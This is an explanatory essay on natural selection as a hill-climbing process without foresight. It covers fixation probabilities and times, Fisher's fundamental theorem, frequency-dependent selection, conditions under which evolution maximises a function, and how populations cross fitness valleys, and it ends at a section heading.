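# Natural Selection as an Optimiser Without Foresight, and Its Limits

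## How natural selection works, and what it would mean for it to have foresight

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common in a population over generations. It is the main explanation biologists give for adaptations, which are features that look designed for a purpose, such as eyes, wings or snake venom. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea together in July 1858, in essays read at a meeting of the Linnean Society of London.

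Selection occurs wherever individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and the variation affects how many offspring an individual leaves. Suppose some rabbits are a little faster than others, parents pass on part of the difference, and foxes catch the slow ones more often. More of the next generation will descend from fast rabbits, and the average rabbit will be slightly faster. This happens without any rabbit wanting it or anyone comparing the two generations and approving the change.

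Many genes exist in alternative versions, called alleles, and new alleles arise by mutation, an error in the copying of DNA. Mutation is random in the sense that a change's usefulness does not affect how likely it is to occur. Selection is not random, because alleles whose carriers leave more offspring tend to spread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues in the essay *An Alien God* that the apparent purpose in nature comes entirely from this correlation between genes and reproduction, working over millions of years.

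Fitness is the expected reproductive output of an allele, organism or strategy, usually relative to its competitors. The selection coefficient, s, measures an allele's advantage. If s = 0.03, carriers have on average 3% more offspring than other members of the population. Chance still affects individuals, so a fast rabbit can die in a flood. Genetic drift is the change in allele frequencies that such chance events cause in a finite population. An allele reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it.

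Drift acts slowly on variation that is already common. Charlesworth (2022) recounts in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* that the founders of population genetics, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, eventually agreed that drift removes variation from a population of n breeding individuals at a rate of 1/(2n) per generation. At that rate, a population of 10,000 breeding individuals would take about 14,000 generations to lose half its variation. A new allele is far more likely to be lost, because it starts as a single copy in one individual.

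### A hill to climb

Wright introduced the fitness landscape in a 1932 paper. As Gavrilets explains in *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*, he meant the paper to explain the mathematical theory of evolution he had published the year before, in plain terms, to an international congress of geneticists. The landscape is a map that gives each genotype (each full set of alleles) a fitness and places genotypes one mutation apart next to each other. Fitter genotypes stand on higher ground. A genotype that no single mutation improves is a local peak, even if there are fitter genotypes elsewhere. Wright drew the landscape as a two-dimensional contour map, but acknowledged that even on conservative assumptions a faithful version would need about 9,000 dimensions.

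If each gene contributed to fitness independently of the others, the map would have one summit and every improving mutation would lead towards it. Wright thought real landscapes were very hilly because alleles that work well in one combination are likely to work badly in another, as the chapter on his diagrams in *Wright's Adaptive Landscape* (2012) explains. Biologists call this dependence epistasis, and they call it sign epistasis when a mutation that is helpful on one genetic background is harmful on another.

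Selection on such a map resembles what computer scientists call hill-climbing, a search that accepts only small changes that improve the current score. Hill-climbing is an optimisation process, meaning a process that reliably moves a system towards states that rank high on some measure, whether or not a mind directs it. Human designers also optimise, but they have foresight, which lets them choose a change for its predicted later consequences even if it makes the design worse at first. For example, an engineer might take apart a working engine to make room for a better one.

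Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the human retina. Its light-sensitive cells sit at the back, and the nerves leave from the front and pass back through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. Other organisms have evolved retinas that face the other way. An engineer could turn the cells round and reroute the nerves in one revision, but no single mutation does both, and an animal with only half the revision cannot see. The example shows that a working alternative exists and that our own lineage has not reached it. It does not establish that every route between the two layouts includes a blind stage, which is an inference about what mutations can do.

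For selection itself to have foresight, an allele would have to spread because of what it will make possible later, while giving its carriers no benefit now or even reducing their number of offspring. If each step in evolution depends only on its present effect on reproduction, selection alone will not take a population through a series of harmful changes to reach a better design. Nor will it prevent a change that increases reproduction now but ruins the population in a thousand generations.

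"Present effect" has to be read fairly broadly, to include effects on copies of the allele in relatives. A gene that takes one unit of resources from its carrier and gives three to a brother can spread, because the brother has an even chance of carrying the same gene. Selection has built animals that plan, but their ability to plan is not evidence that selection has foresight. The picture of a hill also assumes that the hill stays the same shape while the population climbs, which is false when an allele's advantage depends on what the rest of the population is doing.

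### The odds and the time for one useful gene

The simplest model of selection makes the absence of foresight visible. Take organisms with one copy of each gene, and let an allele with advantage s make up a fraction p of the population. In the next generation its share is

p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp).

The right-hand side of the equation contains only the current frequency and current advantage, so a benefit that will arrive in fifty generations has no effect on the result until then.

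The equation is reliable once an allele is common, but most new alleles never become common. Fisher showed why in 1922. While an allele is rare, its carriers hardly compete with each other, so each copy founds a separate family line. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for counts of independent chance events) with mean 1 + s, the chance that the first carrier leaves no copies is e^−(1+s). That is 37% for an allele with no advantage and 33% for an allele with a 10% advantage, a very large one by biological standards.

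J. B. S. Haldane took the calculation to its end in 1927. Let π be the chance that the line founded by one copy survives for good. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring die out, and for Poisson offspring this gives

1 − π = e^−(1+s)π.

For small s, expanding the exponential to second order gives sπ ≈ π²/2, so π ≈ 2s. A mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of fixation. One with a 10% advantage disappears about 80% of the time, which Charlesworth remarks often surprises students. Population size does not appear in the formula because a mutation is mainly at risk of being lost in the first few generations, when there are only a handful of copies however large the population is. Computer simulations in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* followed single variants in a population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for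 each value of s. The results stayed close to 2s for small s and fell below it as s grew, as they must, since a probability cannot exceed one.

As a result, the best available mutation is often lost by chance. Two populations under the same selection pressure can adapt through different genes, depending on which useful mutation happened to survive its first generations. Charlesworth gives the example of human resistance to malaria, which has arisen through many separate genetic changes.

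Much of the theory of multi-step adaptation uses s for the chance of fixation where Haldane has 2s, because the chance depends on how unevenly individuals reproduce. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, prove for a broad class of models that the chance is about 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring per individual. Poisson offspring numbers have a variance of about 1, which gives 2s. In the Moran model, one individual reproduces and one dies at each step. Some individuals die before reproducing and others live through many steps, so lifetime offspring numbers have a variance of 2, and the chance is about s. *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* derives the exact result for a large population, which is 1 − 1/r for a mutant that reproduces at r times the normal rate. With r = 1.03, that is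 2.9%.

The Moran model is usually haploid, meaning that each individual has one copy of every gene, but this does not explain the missing factor of two. The web note *fixation of new alleles* compares haploid and diploid versions of Motoo Kimura's more general formula. In both, a new mutation has a chance of about 2s of becoming fixed, provided that s measures the advantage of carrying one copy.

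How long does a successful allele take? In the model above, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. To go from one copy in N to all but one in N, that ratio has to grow about N²-fold, which takes

2 ln(N)/s generations.

For s = 0.03 and N = 100,000, the time is 768 generations. Because the time depends on the logarithm of N, it rises only to 875 generations in a population five times as large. A weaker advantage increases it much more, to 2,763 generations for s = 0.01 in a population of a million.

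For most of this time, the allele is either very rare or almost universal. In the 768-generation case, it takes about 231 generations to reach 1% of the population, 306 to go from 1% to 99%, and another 231 to finish spreading. Charlesworth (2019) notes in *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* that the formula is least accurate at the two ends, because it leaves out chance, which dominates there. Alleles that survive their early generations have generally had a lucky start, and allowing for this takes about 94 generations off the 768. The formula is therefore still a good enough guide to scale.

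A useful mutation can take longer to arise than to spread. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, considers a population of a million with a copying error rate of one in a hundred million per DNA letter per generation. A particular change appears about once every hundred generations. If each appearance has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, the average wait for one that does is nearly 1,700 generations, while the spread takes about 920.

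### Parts that depend on other parts

Yudkowsky uses these formulas mainly to make an argument about complex adaptations, whose parts are useful only together. Suppose allele A is useful by itself, while allele B gives a 5% advantage to organisms that also carry A and does nothing for the rest. While only 1% of the population carries A, B helps only about 1% of the organisms that carry it, so its average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Once everyone carries A, the same mutation has the full 5% advantage and a 10% chance of fixation, which is a hundred times higher.

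*The Wonder of Evolution*, a companion essay, describes how complex machinery can still evolve this way. Part A spreads because it is useful alone. Part B spreads because A is now reliably present. Then a modified version of A arises that works better but needs B, followed by a third part, C, that needs both. Eventually removing any one part breaks the whole, although no step required two parts to appear together. Yudkowsky's example is DNA, which stores the instructions for proteins, and the ribosome, which builds proteins from them. Each now depends on the other, but RNA can do both jobs, badly, and almost certainly came first.

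Natural selection builds interdependent parts slowly. According to Yudkowsky, each part takes on the order of a thousand generations to spread, and the next cannot properly begin to spread until it has. A programmer can write a hundred such parts in an afternoon and design some of them to serve others that do not yet exist.

The 0.1% figure, however, assumes that A stays at 1%. If A has a 3% advantage of its own, about a sixth of the population carries it after a hundred generations, and half does after about 155. B only needs to survive in the meantime. By Fisher's calculation, even a mutation with no advantage has a 2% chance of lasting a hundred generations, by which time the surviving lines have about 50 copies on average. If we account for A's rise and assume that sex shuffles the two genes freely, B's chance of fixation is roughly 1.5%, which is fifteen times the original figure but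 still far below 10%. So the order of events matters, but B can get its start while A is still spreading.

### Many genes at once

A more general objection is that sexual populations acquire several improvements at once. When parents' genes recombine, their offspring can inherit useful alleles that arose in different individuals. In *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, Stephan (2025) starts from the traditional picture, in which at most one beneficial mutation on a chromosome is spreading through the population at any time. Stephan models what happens when a second arises before the first has finished spreading, and finds that the two can recombine and sweep through the population together.

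Useful mutations that start in different individuals compete with one another, and only recombination reduces this competition. In *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution*, Weissman and Barton (2012) find that this limits a population to not much more than one adaptive substitution per centimorgan every 200 generations. A centimorgan is a stretch of chromosome short enough that recombination breaks it in about 1% of transmissions. At that rate, a genome of 2,000 centimorgans could fix about ten useful alleles per generation, or more than 7,000 in the 768 generations that one allele takes to spread. Many populations will be well below this limit because they have too few useful mutations. The limit is much lower for organisms that rarely exchange genes, such as many microbes, so their useful alleles spread more nearly one at a time.

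Selection also seldom depends on a new mutation. In a paper on what limits a species' geographical range, Barton (2024) stresses that populations hold abundant heritable variation and that selection can quickly push traits such as body size beyond the values found in the original population. An allele that 10% of a large population already carries is in no danger of being lost by chance, and with a 3% advantage it reaches 90% in about 146 generations. Likewise, if Yudkowsky's allele B has drifted to a modest frequency while having no effect, it can spread as soon as A does.

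All of this counts against the claim that complex adaptation must take a thousand generations per part, but not against the claim that selection lacks foresight. Even when ten thousand alleles spread at the same time, each spreads because of its current effect on its carriers. Selection does not favour an allele that is useful only in combination with one that has not yet arisen, however many others are spreading. Adaptations that need several mutations before any of them is useful are therefore a harder case than Yudkowsky's, in which A was useful from the start.

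### Other limits on what selection can do

Natural selection has other limits besides slowness and dependence between parts. Barton and Partridge (2000), in *Limits to natural selection*, surveyed the constraints that population genetics places on adaptation. They emphasised what happens to variation once a population has it, whereas recent discussion had concentrated on the kinds of variation that organisms can produce.

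Drift limits how small an effect selection can act on. Lecture slides from ICTS, a research centre in Bengaluru, give the rule of thumb that s, a mutation's proportional effect on reproduction, has to exceed about 1/Ne. Ne is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. With an Ne of 10,000, a mutation worth one extra offspring in 100,000 spreads or vanishes almost as if it had no effect. Drift can also spread harmful mutations through a whole population. In a Moran population of 100, a mutation that lowers reproduction by 3% still has a 0.15% chance of fixation, about a seventh of the chance for a mutation with no effect. In a population of 1,000, the chance is less than one in a trillion. A strict hill-climber never accepts a step down, so small populations behave less like one than large populations do.

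The same floor implies that selection stops before a trait reaches its optimum. As a trait improves, further improvements tend to bring smaller benefits, until each is too small for selection to act on. The textbook chapter *Evolutionary Population Genetics* (2022) calls this the drift-barrier hypothesis and works out when we should see traits perform better in species with a larger Ne.

Several further limits come from how genomes are organised. *Limits on the Rate of Evolution*, a University of British Columbia lecture page, describes a population in which red colouring has become an advantage. A new allele for red may arise in an individual whose other colour genes are mostly blue. Without sexual reproduction to separate it from the blue alleles, it will probably disappear along with them. Many genes also have several functions, so a mutation that improves one can impair another. Gene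 duplication sometimes relieves this problem, because one copy can change while the other keeps its original function. According to the page, the supply of mutations probably isn't usually the bottleneck, since bodies evolve at very different rates in different lineages while DNA changes at a fairly steady rate. But it can become one in small populations facing new conditions, as an experiment on asexual bacteria showed in 1999.

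When selection replaces one allele with another, carriers of the old allele die early or leave fewer offspring. Bridle and colleagues, drawing on Haldane and on Barton and Partridge, define the "cost of selection" as the number of selective deaths needed to shift a trait by a given amount. A population that has to change quickly in many respects needs more of these deaths, but the number of offspring it produces limits how many it can sustain.

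These limits do not prevent selection from favouring a gene because it makes later adaptation easier. In *Natural Selection: Evolving evolvability* (2000), Partridge and Barton asked whether a yeast prion evolved because it makes yeast more adaptable. The prion is an altered form of a protein, and it changes how well yeast cells grow across a range of environments. A gene that makes adaptation easier benefits from this only after the adaptation has occurred, and only through descendants that still carry the gene.

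## When selection climbs a hill, and when there is no fixed hill to climb

The hill-climbing picture holds exactly in one simple case. Suppose a population contains two types that reproduce by copying themselves, and one type always leaves 1 + s offspring for each one that the other leaves. This is the model behind the earlier formula p′ = p(1 + s)/(1 + sp), where p is the better type's share of the population. Subtracting p gives the change over one generation:

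Δp = s p(1 − p) / (1 + sp).

When s is small, the denominator is close to one, so the change is roughly s p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) measures how mixed the population is. It peaks at one quarter, when the two types are equally common, and shrinks to zero as either takes over, leaving selection little variation to act on. With s = 0.03, the better type gains about 0.74 percentage points in a generation when it makes up half the population, but only 0.03 points when it makes up 1%.

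Mean fitness in this population is 1 + sp, so it changes by s times Δp:

Δ(mean fitness) = s² p(1 − p) / (1 + sp).

Nothing on the right-hand side can be negative, so mean fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when one type has taken over. The numerator, s² p(1 − p), is the variance in fitness, which is the average squared distance of individuals' fitness from the mean. Mean fitness therefore rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. The same rule holds for any number of self-copying types, as long as each type's fitness stays constant.

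### Fisher's theorem

Fisher's 1930 book contains a far more general result, which he named the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It equates the rate of increase in an organism's fitness at any time with its genetic variance in fitness at that time. Since variance cannot be negative, most readers took this to mean that selection always raises a population's mean fitness.

Frank (2011) recounts in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* that Fisher insisted his theorem was exact, but for forty years nearly every commentator attached conditions to it. These included random mating, large populations, genes with independent effects, and fitness that doesn't depend on crowding or on the frequency of types. Several commentators showed that mean fitness can fall when such conditions fail, and the theorem began to look like a rough approximation that Fisher had oversold.

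The geneticist George Price solved the puzzle in 1972, and Warren Ewens published a full proof in 1989. On their reading, Fisher split the change in mean fitness into two parts, and his theorem covers only one. It gives the amount by which mean fitness would rise if selection changed how common each type is while every type kept its present fitness. The other part comes from any changes in the fitness of the types themselves.

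Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, derives the result in a few lines. Let w be an individual's fitness relative to the population mean, and split it into a heritable part g and a remainder e that is uncorrelated with g. According to Price's equation, selection changes the average of any heritable quantity by that quantity's covariance with w. For g, this covariance is the variance of g, because w = g + e. It needs no assumptions about mating, crowding or how genes interact, because their effects all belong to the part of the change that the proof leaves out.

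Fisher called the part left out "deterioration of the environment", using "environment" very broadly. According to *Host–parasite coevolution*, he included the frequencies of other genes and the interactions between them, and thought the evolution of other species probably mattered more than changes in climate. Evolution itself therefore causes much of this deterioration.

It also has to be large. A population that grew by just 0.1% per generation would be about 22,000 times its original size after 10,000 generations, so over long periods the average individual must leave almost exactly one surviving descendant (counting half of each offspring where there are two parents), however much selection has improved the species. Kokko (2021) calls this the stagnation paradox and points out that nobody seriously believes populations grew more slowly in the Triassic than they do now.

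Scholars disagree about how much of this Fisher had worked out. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, think Fisher did not have crowding or competition between types in mind when explaining the deterioration. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, finds a term for the effect of population density in Fisher's own model of total fitness, which is hard to reconcile with that view. Frank likewise attributes to Fisher the idea that better competitors offset the gains from selection.

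Wright often cited Fisher's theorem as a description of how fast a population climbs the landscape. Fisher replied that selection acts on individuals, while Wright's equation treated it as governed by the average condition of the species. In 1958 Fisher added that the existence of a quantity that never decreases over time "is not a general property of natural populations". Wright's special cases do have such a quantity, as does the two-type model above.

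### A type that spreads and leaves everyone worse off

Gardner illustrates the theorem with a population in which selfishness is advantageous. Suppose each individual meets one random partner. The table gives the number of offspring that the individual on the left then has.

| | Partner is restrained | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrained individual** | 3 | 1 |
| **Selfish individual** | 4 | 2 |

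Crowding then kills the same proportion of both types' offspring, which keeps the population at a constant size. A selfish individual has one more offspring than a restrained one would have with the same partner. But an individual of either type has two fewer offspring if its partner is selfish than if its partner is restrained.

Let q be the fraction of the population that is selfish. Selfish individuals have 4 − 2q offspring on average and restrained ones have 3 − 2q, so the selfish type spreads at every value of q. The average across the whole population is 3 − q, which falls from 3 to 2 as q rises from 0 to 1. If 1% of the population is selfish at the start, more than 99% is selfish 24 generations later.

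Fisher's two parts are easy to see when half the population is selfish (q = 0.5). Selfish individuals then have 3 offspring, restrained ones have 2, and the mean is 2.5. One generation of selection raises the selfish share to 60%. If each type still had the same number of offspring, the mean would now be 2.6, a gain of 0.1, which equals the variance in fitness (0.25) divided by the original mean (2.5). But partners are now more often selfish, so everyone has 0.2 fewer offspring and the mean falls to 2.4.

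Selection here is frequency-dependent because a type's advantage depends on how common the types are. Selfish individuals leave a third more offspring than restrained ones when selfishness is rare, and twice as many when it is nearly universal. But mean offspring number can fall without frequency dependence. Suppose restrained individuals had 2 offspring with a restrained partner and 1 with a selfish partner, while selfish individuals had 3 and 1.5. The selfish type would then have the same 50% advantage at every frequency, and the mean would still fall from 2 to 1.5. The mean falls when the spread of the favoured type does enough harm to the conditions under which everyone reproduces.

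Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, give the example of plants competing for light. A stand of short plants could share the same sunlight as a tall stand while using fewer resources to grow stems, but any plant that grew a little taller would gain by shading its neighbours. In some models of consumers and their food, the same kind of competition drives the whole population extinct.

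The result would be different if partners were close relatives. An individual that shows restraint has one fewer offspring, and its partner has two more. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, restraint spreads if the partner's gain, multiplied by the relatedness between the two, exceeds the individual's loss. Here relatedness must be above one half, so full siblings are on the boundary. Gardner shows that Fisher's theorem has a counterpart for inclusive fitness. This measure counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness, and leaves out the relatives' effects on the individual's own reproduction.

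Gardner doubts that a formula for the whole change in mean fitness would be of much interest, since mean fitness is a poor guide to the direction of evolution. In the table, mean fitness is highest when everyone is restrained, yet the population moves steadily away from that state. Comparing the fitness of individuals living under the same conditions does predict the direction of change.

### Three types in a circle

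Selection moves consistently in one direction in the table, but the side-blotched lizard, *Uta stansburiana*, shows that it need not. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe some males that hold territories, some that guard their mates, and some that sneak matings. As in rock, paper, scissors, each strategy has an advantage over one of the others, in this case when that other is common. Territorial males do better than mate-guarders, mate-guarders do better than sneakers, and sneakers do better than territorial males.

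Suppose, with invented numbers, that a male has 2 offspring when he competes with his own type, 3 when he competes with the type he beats, and 1 when he competes with the type that beats him. In a population of territorial males, a rare sneaker has 3 offspring while the others have 2, so sneaking spreads. Once nearly everyone is a sneaker, a rare mate-guarder has 3 and the sneakers have 2. When guarding has taken over, a rare territorial male has the same advantage.

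After three takeovers, every property of the population is back at its original value, even though each winner had 50% more offspring than the males it replaced. A quantity that rose with every takeover would have ended higher than it started, so the three takeovers cannot all be uphill on any one landscape.

Fisher's theorem still applies, in that selection makes a positive contribution to the mean number of offspring every generation, even though the mean doesn't change. Suppose a population has 60% territorial males, 20% mate-guarders and 20% sneakers, with 2, 1.6 and 2.4 offspring respectively. In the next generation the shares are 60%, 16% and 24%. If each type still had the same number of offspring, the mean would rise from 2 to 2.032. But the males now face a different mix of competitors, which lowers the mean by the same 0.032. With the payoffs in this example, the mean is 2 whatever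 the mixture.

With these payoffs, the swings widen with each circuit until chance eliminates one of the types. The model therefore rules out a fixed landscape, but it does not explain how all three types persist among the lizards.

### When selection does maximise something

Mean fitness falls in the selfish population, but the share of selfish individuals still rises at every step. In the circle of three, selection follows no ranking of types. To tell such cases apart in general, biologists use invasion fitness, the long-run growth rate of a rare type in the environment that the established population creates. Environment here means everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other members of its species.

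An established type has zero invasion fitness in its own environment, because in the long run its numbers neither grow without limit nor shrink to nothing. A new type can spread only if its invasion fitness is positive, and even then bad luck may eliminate it early.

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, asked when there is some function of the types that evolution maximises, whatever constraints limit the types available. They proved that such a function exists exactly when the environment affects fitness in an effectively one-dimensional and monotone way. Parvinen and Dieckmann write the condition as

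r(s, E) ~ z(f(s), g(E)).

- r is invasion fitness.
- s is the type or strategy under consideration, such as a body size or an age of first breeding. (In this formula it is not the selection coefficient.)
- E is the environment, which may take a long list of numbers to describe.
- f turns the type into a single number, which one can think of as its ability to cope.
- g turns the environment into a single number, its quality.
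- z combines the two numbers, and increases when either of them does.
- The sign ~ means that the two sides are positive, negative or zero together. They need not be equal, since all that matters is whether a new type can grow.

Showing that the condition is sufficient is easy. An established type has zero invasion fitness in its own environment, so its z there is zero. A newcomer faces the same environment and therefore the same g, so its z is positive only if its f is higher than the established type's. Every successful invasion thus raises f, which is the height of a fixed hill. Proving that the condition is also necessary is harder.

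Metz and colleagues give the example of birds competing for nest sites. Suppose there are 100 sites, and a bird that gets one raises 3 young. Half of all birds, old and young, survive the winter. In spring the survivors take sites at random, and those without a site die. Each spring 200 birds compete, so each has a 50% chance of a site. A mutant that raises 4 young at first multiplies by 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25 each year, because a successful parent and its young make five birds. Once the mutant has taken over, 250 birds compete for the 100 sites, so each has a 40% chance, and the old type would multiply by only 0.8 a year. Here f is the number of young and g is the chance of a site.

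As the birds have become better at raising young, their environment has become worse. Metz and colleagues prove that this always happens, because if f goes up, g has to come down to keep the established type's growth at zero. They call this a pessimisation principle. Evolution minimises the quality of the environment, and the type that can cope with the worst conditions remains. For example, when several microbes compete for a single nutrient in a steady environment, the one that can survive on the lowest concentration of it wins.

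### How special the condition is

Two types that can each invade the other also violate the condition, because a type must rank above any type it can invade, and two types can't each rank above the other. *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* (Gyllenberg, Metz and Service, 2011) shows that a single such pair, or a single circle of three types, is enough to rule out a function that evolution maximises.

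Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a model of an animal that breeds once, at age one or age two. For example, if early breeders have 4 offspring each and late breeders have 9, but at most half of the animals that wait survive to breed, waiting yields at most 4.5 offspring on average. Crowding lowers that survival as more animals wait, so waiting is better than breeding early when few animals do it and worse when most do. For suitable levels of crowding, selection holds the population at half of each type. The environment is two-dimensional because crowding among newborns affects the offspring of both types equally, while crowding among waiting animals affects only late breeders, so no single number can represent both.

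Small changes to the ecology can alter what evolution maximises, or whether it maximises anything. For a long time, many epidemiologists assumed that a disease evolves to maximise R0, the number of hosts that one case infects in a population otherwise free of the disease. Gyllenberg and colleagues compare several models of a fatal disease that differ only in how crowding regulates the hosts. If crowding lowers the birth rate, evolution maximises R0. If healthy hosts raise everyone's death rate in proportion to their number, evolution maximises a different function. If infected hosts raise the death rate too, it does not maximise any function.

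Metz and colleagues conclude that evolution maximises a function only in rather special cases. They suspect that such functions appear so often in published models because biologists, knowingly or not, build models that have them. Dieckmann and Ferrière go further and argue that the condition for having such a function is almost never met in nature, where many features of the environment matter at once. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) also report that recent work finds that evolution rarely optimises. These mainly theoretical arguments show that an exact maximum requires a very particular kind of model, but they do not measure how far real populations depart from one. If one feature of the environment matters much more than the rest, a fixed hill could still be a good approximation for a long time.

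Predictions from optimisation often succeed, even though the condition is so rarely met. Gyllenberg and colleagues explain this convincingly. At a stable end point of evolution, the established type has the highest invasion fitness available in the environment it has created. A biologist who measures that environment and works out the best foraging strategy for it will therefore often find that the animals use that strategy. But this method cannot be used to predict which environment evolution will lead to, so it is of little help in predicting the effects of a new fishing policy or a warmer climate, which themselves change the environment.

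### Whether to call evolution an optimiser

People who accept all of this mathematics still disagree about whether evolution is an optimisation process. Some say it plainly is, because very few arrangements of matter can see or fly, and selection has produced such arrangements many times. Yudkowsky takes this view in his essays, while stressing how slow and blind the process is. Gardner writes that Fisher's theorem captures the "optimizing quality" of selection, since selection's direct effect is always towards higher fitness. Gardner does not claim that organisms are perfect, but considers it useful to assume so in research, because a failed prediction usually means that the biologist has misunderstood something about the organism.

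Selection seems to qualify as an optimiser even if nothing in nature represents or calculates fitness. Some writers on machine learning define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it, which excludes evolution but seems too strict. For example, a standard way of finding one divided by the square root of four is to multiply a number y by 1.5 − 2y² and repeat with the result. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.396, 0.470 and 0.497, and the results settle at 0.5, although no step calculates how far y is from the answer. Similarly, selection between two types of constant fitness raises mean fitness without anything computing the mean.

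The lizards support a better objection. An optimiser moves towards a goal, but if evolution can go round in circles, it is unclear what its goal is. Defenders of the word "optimiser" can answer that evolution always favours whatever leaves more copies, and that only the way to do so changes. They can compare evolution to a chess program that learns by playing against itself. The program's opponent changes as it learns, so in principle it could go round in circles too, yet most people would call its training optimisation.

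Chess has a fixed rule for who wins a game, but that does not guarantee a fixed ranking of players, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. In evolution, the score is always reproduction, but there may be no fixed ranking of types. I think people disagree about whether evolution is an optimiser because those who say it is usually have the scoring in mind, while those who object usually have the ranking in mind.

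The word "optimiser" is empty if we choose the function being maximised after seeing the outcome. Gyllenberg and colleagues point out that once we know where evolution ended up, we can always invent a function that is highest there. A rock would count as an optimiser by the same method, since it maximises a function that equals one at its present position and zero everywhere else. To be informative, the function has to come from facts about how the types live, before anyone knows which type won.

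If a process needs only a fixed way of keeping score to count as an optimiser, evolution is one wherever there is heritable variation in reproduction. Selection's direct effect on mean fitness is then never negative, and organisms will tend to look designed for reproducing in the conditions their ancestors faced. But the population will not necessarily grow faster, live in a better environment or become less likely to die out, and a lizard's descendants would not necessarily outcompete its distant ancestors.

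If an optimiser needs a fixed ranking, evolution is one only where the condition of Metz and colleagues holds, as it does for the nesting birds but not for the lizards or the animals that breed at two different ages. Where the ranking exists, evolution may still be maximising selfishness, but biologists can make much stronger predictions. Each type that takes over would beat every earlier type, and a biologist who knows the ranking and the available types can say which will win.

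## Adaptations that need several mutations before any of them pays

Even on a fixed landscape, a strict hill-climber stops at the first local peak it reaches, although much higher ground may be two steps away. Natural selection would stop there too if mutations that are useless or harmful on their own always disappeared before a second mutation could make them useful.

Molecules provide simple examples of mutations that work only together. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* mentions amino acids that touch inside a protein and letters that pair up in RNA. Changing one partner can spoil the fit, and a matching change in the other can restore it. Some pathogens need several mutations to escape a host's immune system, and the bacteria that evolved to feed on citrate may be another case.

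*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) calculates how long populations take to acquire such combinations. In the simplest case, N individuals reproduce without sex and have one copy of each gene. The first mutation occurs with probability μ per individual per generation and lowers the fitness of its carriers, called intermediates, by δ. A second mutation, also with probability μ, turns an intermediate into a double mutant with an advantage of s over the original type. The route crosses a fitness valley if δ is above zero and a plateau if δ is zero. Without sex, mutations from different individuals cannot combine, so both must occur in the same line of descent.

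### Two ways across

In a small population, the first mutation can spread to every individual by drift, although it does no good. The second mutation is then useful as soon as it appears, and selection can spread it. Biologists call this sequential fixation.

A neutral mutation has a 1/N chance of fixation, because each of the N individuals is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole future population. About Nμ first mutations arise per generation, so one that will reach fixation arises every 1/μ generations on average, whatever the population size. If μ is one in a hundred million, the average wait is a hundred million generations.

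A harmful mutation is less likely than a neutral one to spread through the whole population, especially if the population is large. If the mutation reduces fitness by 1%, its chance of doing so is about 0.6% in a population of 100 and one in two million in a population of 1,000.

Large populations can also cross a fitness valley by stochastic tunnelling, in which one of the intermediates acquires the second mutation while intermediates are still rare. The double mutant's descendants then replace both the original type and the intermediates. Only a few members of the population are ever in the valley.

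### The lucky lineage

The chance that a single intermediate leads to a successful double mutant depends partly on how long its line of descendants lasts. Most lines die out within a few generations, leaving very few opportunities for a second mutation. A few last far longer, and Weissman and colleagues show that these lines matter most when the intermediate is neutral.

Let q be the chance that a neutral line survives for T generations. In their Moran-type model, each further generation reduces q by about q², so q ≈ 1/T. (With Poisson offspring numbers the chance is about 2/T, which gives the earlier figure of 2% for a hundred generations.) The average size of all lines, counting extinct ones as zero, stays at one individual because the mutation neither helps nor harms. Since only about one line in T survives, the survivors must average about T members each.

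A line that lasts 1,000 generations grows to about 1,000 individuals, so over its lifetime there are roughly 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, opportunities for the second mutation. In general, a line that lasts T generations provides about T² opportunities.

Each opportunity produces a double mutant with probability μ, and the double mutant survives its risky early generations with probability s. A line that lasts T generations therefore produces a surviving double mutant with probability about μsT², as long as that is well below one. The chance of a line lasting that long is 1/T, so the contribution from such lines is μsT. Since this grows with T, the rare long-lived lines contribute more than all the common short-lived ones.

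The growth stops when μsT² reaches one, at T = 1/√(μs), because a line that lasts any longer is already very likely to succeed. The chance that a line lasts that long is about **√(μs)**, so this is also roughly the chance that a neutral intermediate succeeds.

If the intermediate is harmful, selection cuts these long-lived lines short. It has little effect on a line with far fewer than 1/δ members, but lines hardly ever grow much beyond that size. The luckiest lines now last about 1/δ generations. A line has probability δ of lasting that long, and one that does provides about 1/δ² opportunities for the next mutation, so the chance of success is δ × μs/δ², or **μs/δ**.

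Both results also follow from one equation. Let p be the chance that an intermediate's line succeeds. Three things can happen to the intermediate:

- It dies, at rate 1, and the chance falls from p to zero.
- It divides, at rate 1 − δ, and the chance rises from p to 2p − p², the chance that at least one of two lines succeeds.
- It produces a successful double mutant, at rate μs, and the chance rises to one.

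These changes have to cancel out on average, because p already takes account of everything that might happen later. When p, δ and μ are small, this gives

p² + δp = μs.

If δ is much smaller than 2√(μs), the δp term hardly matters and p ≈ √(μs). If δ is much larger, the p² term hardly matters and p ≈ μs/δ.

### How long the wait is

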